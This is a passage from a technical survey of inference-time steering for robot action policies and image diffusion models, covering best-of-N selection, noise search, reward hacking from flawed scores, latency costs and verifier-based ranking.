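The reward model mattered more than the method. The pessimistic method did clearly better on school maths with the weakest reward model, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N, far beyond the point where ranking with a weak reward model starts to lose accuracy.

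### The wrong yardstick for best-of-N?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) later questioned the assumptions of that analysis, which Block co-wrote. It objects that squared error depends on the scale of the score, but best-of-N's choices do not. If the verifier gave the broken movement 200 points instead of 2, ε² would rise from 0.004 to 40, but best-of-N would make the same choices. Reward models also usually learn from comparisons, so there may be no true numerical reward to measure them against.

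Sriraman and Block therefore measure the reward model's error, ε_pair, by how often its ranking of two ordinary outputs differs from the true preference, counting a difference over a tie as half. In the bowl example, ε_pair is about 0.0011. They measure success by the win rate, or how often the selected output beats an ordinary sample from the base policy. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal on these measures up to a logarithmic factor.

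Too large an N still causes reward hacking, and their remedy is simpler than rejection sampling. The system generates N candidates, sorts them by score and picks one at random from the top 1/M. The shortfall in win rate is then at most a constant times

E_M + M · ε_pair + 1/N

where E_M is the part of q* that remains out of reach if no output may become more than M times as likely as before. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks. With M = 10, the top tenth of chunks in the bowl example consists of 9.9 percentage points of proper reaches and 0.1 of broken ones. The robot therefore makes a proper reach in 99% of runs once N is large, and more candidates do no harm. M still needs tuning, since with M = 1,000 the top group contains only broken movements.

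Sriraman and Block also prove that the pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate. But a win rate counts every loss equally, whether the robot puts a glass down slightly off target or smashes it. When the outcome is simply success or failure, as in most robot experiments, expected reward and win rate are equivalent, so both analyses support ordinary best-of-N with a carefully chosen N. If some failures are much worse than others, a low rate of disagreement gives little protection, and a developer needs to know how large the verifier's mistakes can be.

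### Choosing how hard to optimise

Choosing N carefully requires some information about true quality. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the point where further optimisation stops helping. The developer collects a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores, for example from people or a slower and better reward model. The method then replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1. The best number of candidates n satisfies

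∫₀¹ r*(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

where r*(u) is the true quality of the outputs at percentile u. The left side is proportional to the change in average true quality as n increases. In the bowl example, the solution is 44.

HedgeTune can also choose the weight λ in soft best-of-N, or the average number of candidates in a variant that Khalaf and colleagues call best-of-Poisson. This variant draws the number of candidates at random before each choice. It comes very close to the tilted distribution with only one setting to tune.

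The method relies on a theorem that true quality either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. Suppose a verifier ranks outputs so that, from bottom to top, 50% are bad, 40% good, 9.9% bad and 0.1% good. Best-of-N then selects a good output 40% of the time with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. A single peak is certain if true quality first rises and then falls along the verifier's ranking. Without evidence of that, a developer should test a wide range of n instead of stopping at the first peak.

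In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the 5% it ranked highest. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on preference labels from a larger one, which stood in for the true reward, and in some runs added errors to a quarter of the labels. Where true quality rose and then fell, tuning λ recovered the peak. Tuning couldn't repair a proxy that conflicted with the true reward from the start, but it did reveal that the proxy was useless, because the best λ was then zero, which means not steering at all.

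### Noise that stays close, outputs that don't

Searching over the initial noise can optimise a score much harder than ranking a few dozen samples can. Direct noise optimisation (DNO), a method for image models, repeatedly changes the noise along the gradient of the score. It also keeps the noise statistically similar to Gaussian noise, which is meant to prevent reward hacking. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that limits on the noise are not enough, because two similar noise vectors can produce very different images.

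Their proof uses a toy sampler that works on a single number. Each step multiplies the number by θ, which is greater than one, and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ. After many steps from two starting values z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the results is approximately

(θ² − 1) · (z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²)

With θ = 3 and σ = 0.1, starting values 0.1 apart give a divergence of 4. The means of the two sets of results are then 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the sets hardly overlap. Gökmen and colleagues found that π0.5's sampler instead shrinks differences in the noise about a thousandfold. The same limit on the noise can therefore be too loose for one model and too strict for another.

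MIRA instead penalises changes in the output. The exact KL divergence between the image distributions is too hard to compute, so the method compares the noise the network predicts in the original and optimised runs. The penalty is positive if the squared size of these predictions is smaller in the optimised run and negative if it is larger, so it only roughly approximates a distance.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45 animal prompts, DNO raised a learned aesthetic score from 5.4 to 9.0, but some of its pictures no longer showed the animal. When the score rewarded darkness, DNO produced almost black images. On a separate measure of how well the pictures matched their prompts, MIRA scored 26.0 and DNO 23.0. A hundred volunteers preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons, but the figure was 56% on the newer SDXL model, with a different score and different prompts.

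MIRA avoids reward hacking partly because it optimises very little. It raised the aesthetic score only to 5.6, whereas the best of 50 ordinary samples reached 6.1 in a third of the time. When Zhai and colleagues gave both methods the same time, GPT-4o, as judge, chose MIRA's pictures over best-of-50's on 53% of the prompts, which is close to a tie. The penalty makes a noise search safer, but for this score it's unclear whether the search is worth the time it takes.

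### Adversarial pictures

Following a gradient can produce adversarial examples, inputs with small patterns that cause a network to misjudge them badly. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran DNO on SDXL to raise PickScore, a model's prediction of which pictures people prefer. In one series of pictures, the score rose from 21.8 to 25.1 over 30 steps while unnatural patterns spread through the textures and made the picture visibly worse.

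Their own method makes such patterns harder to produce. It splits the noise into coarse and fine components, freezes the fine ones and searches only the coarse ones, which control the layout. The search uses the cross-entropy method, described earlier for golden tickets, so it never follows the reward model's gradient. This should prevent fine adversarial textures, but it cannot rule out hacking that needs no fine detail, such as an almost black picture.

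Ye, Duan and colleagues check for reward hacking by raising one of five scores and watching the other four. If steering exploits a quirk of one reward model, the other scores should fall. The method generally beat its competitors on those scores too. The check would be stronger if the scores were less closely related. At least three of the five use versions of CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, so they may miss the same flaws.

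Similar tests for robots would need measures that the search did not use, such as whether the object ends up in the right place. Critics and verifiers trained on ordinary attempts have no training data on the movements produced by extreme noise vectors, such as those Gökmen and colleagues found in their longest searches.

### A KL penalty mainly delays the problem

Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward when they trained image models. But at similar rewards, models trained with the penalty had much the same faults as those trained without it. The formula for the tilted distribution suggests why, since the penalty only determines how far the policy moves in the direction set by the scores.

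The faults depended on the reward. Rewards based on human preferences led to recurring styles, colours and layouts. A reward for placing the right objects in the picture often led to worse shortcuts, such as simplified or missing backgrounds, and these could appear very early in training. The objects were correct, but the reward did not require the rest of the picture to be good.

Adding a human-preference reward to the object reward restored much of the background and made the compositions more natural. Liang and colleagues gave each reward its own output in the critic, because a shared output learned slowly from rewards on different scales. Training on several rewards delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts if training continued long enough, so they also recommend stopping early. A second reward helps only if it penalises the shortcut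 the first one allows. For example, adding a speed reward to a robot's success reward would not discourage rough handling.

### Different objectives for different denoising steps

Many training methods apply the reward for the finished output equally to every denoising step. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that this encourages shortcuts, because early steps have little reliable connection to the final reward and late steps can raise it mainly by exaggerating details. Their method divides denoising into three stages:

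1. In the early stage, the model earns a reward for moving away from the initial noise. This stage ends when the ratio of signal to noise levels off.
2. In the middle stage, the model trains on the user's reward, with an extra term that encourages variety.
3. When the match between the estimated picture and the prompt stops changing much, the last stage begins. Training then encourages stable convergence instead of a higher reward.

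Yan and colleagues report average gains of about 27% in reward scores and 9% in diversity. Their test for reward hacking compares models with the same aesthetic score, so a method can't look better just by optimising less. At equal scores, their method did better than the alternatives on measures of fidelity, diversity and richness.

Giving every denoising step the same reward can't be the only cause of reward hacking, because Liang and colleagues' critic estimates the reward separately at each step and their models still learned shortcuts. The early reward in Yan and colleagues' method is also a proxy, since it measures distance from the initial noise, which nobody wants for its own sake. The method could be a poor fit for a robot that has to choose between two bowls, because early denoising steps often determine that choice and would not receive the user's reward.

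### How the failure differs between stages

The same faulty score causes different problems depending on where it enters.

| Stage | How reward hacking shows itself | Can turning a setting down undo it? | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Many outputs share the same shortcut | Usually not. The developer has to retrain or return to an earlier version | The developer, with tests that the reward does not cover |
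| Initial noise | Strange outputs, or one bad habit in every chunk if the noise is fixed | Yes, with a shorter search or ordinary random noise | Anyone who compares the outputs with ordinary samples |
| Guidance | The score rises while movements become jerky or grasps fail | Yes, with a weaker push on the next chunk | The user, if they watch the robot |
| Ranking | Rare, overrated outputs become common | Yes, with fewer candidates or a random choice from a larger top group | The developer, by comparing true success at several values of N |
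| Editing | The movement matches the requested correction but the task fails | Yes, with smaller edits or none | The user for edits by hand, the developer for learned corrections |

Turning a setting down restores the base policy's behaviour for later outputs, but it doesn't undo damage already done, such as a glass that a robot has broken. A developer therefore has to look for reward hacking before deployment, in simulation or with objects that don't matter.

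Ranking is probably the hardest case for a user to notice. Each selected movement could have come from the base policy, so a single failure looks like bad luck. In the bowl example with 44 candidates, the robot knocks the bowl over in only 4% of choices, and nothing in those movements shows that the verifier caused them. The verifier's effect is visible only in the failure rate, which is 43 times as high as without ranking.

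Reward hacking from training is hard to notice because every output has the same fault and the user may never have seen the base policy's outputs for comparison. A developer can keep the base policy and run both policies on the same tasks. The tests should include at least one measure that was not used in training or in choosing when to stop, because a measure used to select the final version becomes another proxy to exploit.

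## Computing cost, delay and data needs, and how methods are combined

Most of the work of training is done before the robot is deployed. Guidance, ranking and noise search require additional computation at every decision, meaning each time the policy generates a new action chunk. The better choice therefore depends on how many decisions the robot will make, how quickly it must make them, and how often the user's wishes change.

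### Network passes per decision

An unsteered policy with K denoising steps needs K passes through its network for each decision. Guidance adds only one gradient computation per step, because a method such as *Guided Action Flow* (2026) takes the gradient at the estimate of the finished chunk instead of differentiating through the whole sampling process. Repeated correction performs each guided step M times. Ranking runs the policy N times but can process the candidates in parallel. A noise search repeats the whole sampling process at each of its S optimisation steps.

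In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) timed π0.5 on one GPU with five denoising steps. The table gives their measurements for three methods and estimates based on those measurements for the other two. A robot has 143 milliseconds per decision at seven decisions a second, and 67 milliseconds at 15.

| Method | Passes | Gradients | Delay | Fast enough for 7 per second? | For 15 per second? |
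|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | K = 5 | 0 | 76 ms | Yes | No |
| Guidance | K = 5 | K = 5 | 97 ms | Yes | No |
| Ranking, N = 16 | N·K = 80, in parallel | 0 | 115 ms | Yes | No |
| Repeated correction, M = 4 | M·K = 20 | M·K = 20 | 170–250 ms (estimate) | No | No |
| Noise search, S = 100 | S·K = 500 | S·K = 500 | 5 s (estimate) | No | No |

The delay grows more slowly than the number of passes because π0.5 processes the images and the instruction only once per decision. Its predecessor, π0, takes 46 milliseconds to do this on the same GPU. If π0.5 takes equally long, each denoising step adds about 6 milliseconds without guidance and 10 with it. The lower estimate for repeated correction applies if the score uses the noisy chunk directly, because the score's gradient then doesn't have to pass through the network.

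Parallel processing doesn't always keep ranking this fast. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 56 milliseconds for one π0.5 candidate and 445 for 16 on a newer GPU. Software also affects delay. In *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering*, the unsteered π0.5 took 400 milliseconds on the same GPU model that Black, Galliker and Levine used. It ran ten denoising steps instead of five, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Delays can therefore be compared only within a study.

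Guidance is better suited than ranking to producing rare behaviours. Ranking may need hundreds of candidates to find one, but Du and Song point out that guidance can reach one in a single denoising sequence.

### Deciding while the robot moves

A robot can send commands much faster than it makes decisions, because each chunk contains many commands. If a decision takes δ seconds and commands are Δt apart, the delay in commands is

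d = ⌊ δ / Δt ⌋

At 50 commands a second, a delay of 120 milliseconds spans six commands. A robot that waits for each decision pauses between chunks of commands. It can avoid the pause by computing the next chunk while it executes the current one, but the new chunk may not fit the movement already under way. For example, the old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, and switching between them would jerk the arm.

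Black, Galliker and Levine solve this with a form of guidance called real-time chunking. The first d commands of the new chunk must match those the robot will execute while the new chunk is being computed. Later commands that overlap with the old chunk have to match it less and less closely, and those beyond the overlap are free. In tests on six real two-armed tasks, adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot's progress, whereas a robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower.

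If a chunk contains H commands, the robot has to execute at least d of them before switching, and at least d must remain to cover the next delay, so d can be at most H/2. With 50 commands at 20-millisecond intervals, the delay can be up to half a second, which is enough for guidance or moderate ranking but not for a long noise search. The robot still acts on an observation up to half a second old when the new chunk begins, so it may move smoothly but react slowly to a person's hand.

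### Access, attempts and attention

The next table compares the other requirements. The numbers of attempts come from experiments described in earlier sections.

| Method | Access to the policy | Robot attempts beforehand | Labels and other data | Human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on preferences | Weights | 150 per preference | The user's choice of the best attempts | Judging attempts |
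| Learning to choose the noise | Noise and resulting action | 40–80 per task | Success or failure | Supervising practice |
| Guidance from a click or sketch | Every denoising step | None | A calibrated camera | One input per request |
| Guidance from a critic | Every denoising step | 500,000 simulated steps per task | A reward | Defining the reward |
| Ranking by predicted success | Finished outputs | 60 per task | Success or failure | Marking attempts |
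| Ranking by fit with the instruction | Finished outputs | None | Existing demonstrations with reworded instructions | None after the instruction |
| Correction by hand | Ability to continue from a new state | None | None | Throughout the task |

Learning to choose the noise adds only a small network at run time. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) applies DSRL, Wagenmaker and colleagues' version of this method, to large policies that respond slowly, and reports that they improve much faster than with learned corrections to the actions.

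### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs T seconds of GPU time, a steered decision takes c_s seconds, and a decision by the trained policy takes c_t. If both behave equally well, training is cheaper after

n = T / (c_s − c_t)

decisions. The table assumes that training takes 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 seconds, and that the trained policy decides as fast as the unsteered one. The delays come from the measurements above, with 8 milliseconds for the verifier in the first row.

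| Steering that training replaces | Extra time per decision | Break-even | Non-stop use at two decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates, 453 ms instead of 56 | 397 ms | 0.9 million decisions | 5 days |
| 16 candidates, 115 ms instead of 76 | 39 ms | 9.2 million decisions | 53 days |
| Guidance, 97 ms instead of 76 | 21 ms | 17 million decisions | 99 days |

A fleet of robots that share one objective reaches these numbers quickly. But if a user changes their preference every day, a robot that runs for eight hours a day makes only 57,600 decisions under each preference. Even in the first row, training would then have to take less than 6.4 GPU-hours to be worthwhile.

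GPU time is often a smaller burden than collecting data from people. Tang and colleagues trained their noise-choosing network in less than a minute, and in the first row, using it would save that much time after about 150 decisions. But a person first had to steer the robot through ten successful runs of each task.

### The same data for a policy or a verifier

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues compared training with selection. They took a large set of robot demonstrations, reworded each instruction in 16 ways, and used this data either to fine-tune π0 or to train a verifier, CoVer, for use with an unchanged π0. Fine-tuning the policy took 5.4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while training the verifier took 1.3 × 10²⁰. Three verifiers work together at run time, but even if the second figure covers only one of them, training all three would take less computation than fine-tuning the policy.

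CoVer turns the image and instruction into one vector, and the recent and proposed actions into another. The score s is the similarity of the two vectors. In a training batch of B examples, the loss for example i is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

where sᵢⱼ compares situation i with the actions from example j. A matching term compares each action with all the situations. The loss is small if a situation fits its own actions much better than those from other examples, so training needs no failed attempts. Some of the other actions may also suit the situation, and the loss then wrongly treats them as mistakes.

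At run time, the system works as follows:

1. Before the task starts, a vision-language model looks at the scene and writes eight versions of the user's instruction. This takes about 11 seconds.
2. At each decision, π0 generates five candidates for each version.
3. CoVer scores all 40 candidates against the user's original instruction.
4. The system selects the version with the best average score, and then the best candidate for that version.

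Rewording the instruction makes the candidates more varied and can also prevent confusion. For example, VLAs often took a red Coca-Cola can when told to fetch a Red Bull, and asking for "the blue can" avoided the misleading word "red".

The main simulated test used instructions with deliberately difficult wording. It included four familiar tasks and three with unfamiliar objects and clutter. The table gives average success rates.

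| System | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 trained on reworded instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Trained π0 with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% |

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues report gains of 22 percentage points on familiar tasks and 13 in unfamiliar scenes. These figures compare the trained policy with and without CoVer, so they measure the benefit of adding verification to training. Comparing the third and fourth rows is a fairer test of where to use the data, and there the verifier leads by 13 points on familiar tasks and 12 in unfamiliar scenes.

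On a real robot, CoVer beat the trained policy by an average of 45 points, but this large figure is based on only two tasks, with leads of 30 and 60 points. With π0.5 on three harder simulated tasks, CoVer raised average success from 3.8% to 13.1%, and most of the gain came from one task, scrubbing a pan.

The comparison uses equal training data but unequal computation at run time. The trained policy generates one chunk per decision, while CoVer chooses among 40 and also benefits from the vision-language model's knowledge of the scene. With π0, generating one candidate took 344 milliseconds and generating 32 took 748, and the verifier added 8 milliseconds. The 40 candidates used in the experiments would probably take nearly 0.9 seconds, which is fast enough for moving a carrot to a plate but too slow for catching a ball.

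The saving in training computation also runs out eventually. A policy with 3 billion parameters needs about 1.8 × 10¹² operations to process 300 tokens of image and text. If the candidates share none of this work, 39 extra candidates need 7 × 10¹³ operations per decision, which uses up the 4.1 × 10²⁰ operations saved in training after about 6 million decisions. A robot that makes one decision a second would reach that point after almost ten weeks of non-stop work. After that, the reason to prefer CoVer is its higher success rate.

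### Planning once and checking cheaply

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues consult the slow vision-language model only once, before the robot moves. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, do the same but use the model to draw a path for the gripper, marked by five to ten points on the first camera image. At each decision, the policy generates five candidates. The system projects their gripper positions into the image and keeps the candidate closest to the path. This geometric check takes less than a millisecond and needs no trained verifier.

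The real robot sends 15 commands a second and executes eight before deciding again, so it has about 0.53 seconds per decision. Ranking candidates raised average success by 12.6 percentage points on four simulated tasks and by 35 points in the real-robot tests. Those tests covered two policies, with two tasks each and 50 trials per task. In simulation, using more than eight candidates added little benefit.

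The path stays fixed, so it becomes wrong if someone moves the object. It also gives little information about the grasp, since two candidates can trace the same line in the image while one closes the gripper too early. The check is useful mainly where the policy can already grasp the object but often moves the wrong way. More generally, a check that needs so little computation still doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate the candidates.

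### Steering one-step policies through their noise

A one-step policy produces the whole chunk in a single pass, so a noise search no longer has to differentiate through a chain of denoising steps. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering* uses this to avoid obstacles that appear only after training. Its method, INSPO, minimises

cost(z) = penalties for rule violations by the chunk F(o, z) + c · ( ‖z‖² / D − 1 )²

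The last term, with weight c, keeps the noise vector z close to its usual length, √D. INSPO improves 8 to 32 noise vectors in parallel and can stop once one of them gives a safe movement for the commands the robot is about to execute. If several do, it picks the vector that has changed least. Half of the vectors in the next search start from the best ones in the current search, because successive decisions are usually similar.

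The table shows results with obstacles on the T-block task, where the policies received exact positions, and on ten LIBERO tasks. For guidance and INSPO, it gives the setting with the highest score or success rate. Runs with a collision count as failures.

| Method | T-block: score | T-block: runs with collisions | T-block: time per decision | LIBERO: success | LIBERO: runs with collisions | LIBERO: time per decision |
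|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step policy, guidance | 65.7 | 2% | 0.89 s | 60% | 18% | 0.57 s |
| One-step policy, unsteered | 15.1 | 76% | 0.01 s | 8% | 92% | 0.12 s |
| One-step policy, best of 32 | 28.8 | 54% | 0.01 s | 6% | 94% | 0.15 s |
| One-step policy, edited actions | 46.6 | 28% | 0.01 s | 60% | 14% | 2.22 s |
| One-step policy, INSPO | 69.3 | 0% | 0.03 s | 86% | 2% | 0.43 s |

On the T-block task, INSPO was about 30 times as fast as guidance with 100 denoising steps. Guidance with ten steps took 0.09 seconds and scored 64.3, which suggests that much of INSPO's speed advantage comes from comparing it with a slow sampler. The one-step policy was also weaker to begin with, scoring 81 without obstacles, compared with 92 for the multi-step policy.

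With the large VLA, INSPO saved only 0.14 seconds on average, and its delay varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.64 seconds compared with 0.03 for guidance. Some decisions must therefore have taken far longer than the average. A robot that relies on INSPO needs a safe fallback, such as braking, in case the search doesn't finish in time. INSPO's main advantage on LIBERO was safety rather than speed. On a real robot with a smaller policy, it averaged 0.06 seconds per decision and lifted a block past an obstacle in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for ranking and 2 without steering.

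### Steering first, then training on the results

Methods can also work together. Ranking several guided candidates takes N·K passes and N·K gradients, which Liang and colleagues found worthwhile for images. A cheaper combination uses steering to collect training data and then stops steering. Zhang and Shah do this in three steps:

1. The policy attempts tasks while the drawn path ranks its candidates.
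2. The system keeps the successful attempts and discards the rest.
3. The policy trains on these attempts by ordinary behaviour cloning.

In simulation, training on 656 successful attempts raised average success by 9.7 percentage points over the original policy. Ranking had raised it by 12.6 points, so the trained policy kept about three quarters of that gain while generating only one candidate per decision. Most of the improvement came from stacking blocks, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The other three tasks gained less than four points on average.

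Zhang and Shah compared these attempts with human demonstrations on real robots, using 20 to 100 of either kind. Both worked about equally well. With 50 examples of picking up a computer mouse, the robot succeeded 65% of the time using its own attempts and 60% using demonstrations, a difference of one success, since each result comes from 20 trials. Using the robot's attempts means people don't have to give demonstrations, but someone still has to reset the scene, and the system needs a reliable way to recognise success.

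Repeating the cycle of selection and training can improve results more than ranking alone. In the two-bowl example, the best of eight candidates goes to the right bowl 57% of the time. If a policy learns to imitate those choices exactly, the best of eight new candidates goes there 99.9% of the time. Mistakes grow in the same way. A broken movement that makes up 0.1% of samples but always gets the top score rises to 0.8% after one round and 6% after two. Discarding failed attempts interrupts this growth, as long as the success test doesn't make the same mistake as the verifier.

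### Distilling a slow method into a fast policy

Training on steered attempts builds one objective into the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues propose a more flexible version for their stochastic sampling method, which they leave to future work. A new policy would take the user's input, such as a click, along with the observation, and learn to produce the movement that slow sampling would have found. The user could then keep changing the target, and each decision would take K passes instead of M·K passes with gradients. The new policy would copy any failures of the slow method unless the developer removed them from the training data.

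Real-time chunking is a tested example of moving guidance into training. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) fixes the first few commands of each demonstrated chunk and trains the policy to generate the rest, randomly varying the number of fixed commands to cover different delays. The demonstration already contains the correct continuation, so producing training data doesn't require running the slow method. Chen and colleagues' labelled pixel positions work similarly, since a recorded movement to an object shows what the policy should do when the user selects that object.

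With a successor to π0.5, the trained version took 108 milliseconds per decision, including communication with a remote computer, compared with 135 for guidance. On a real robot, both performed about equally well at building boxes and making espresso. In simulation, the trained version did better at delays of two or more commands and very slightly worse at shorter ones. Both versions had 8,000 steps of fine-tuning for these tasks, with 512 examples per step. The trained version therefore requires little extra computation from a developer who is fine-tuning anyway, but much more from one who wants to keep an existing policy frozen.

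The trained version is less flexible. It must match the fixed commands exactly, whereas guidance can give later commands gradually less weight. The developer also has to choose the range of delays before training. To restore the gradual transition without slowing the robot down, *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) trains the policy with a separate weight for each overlapping command.
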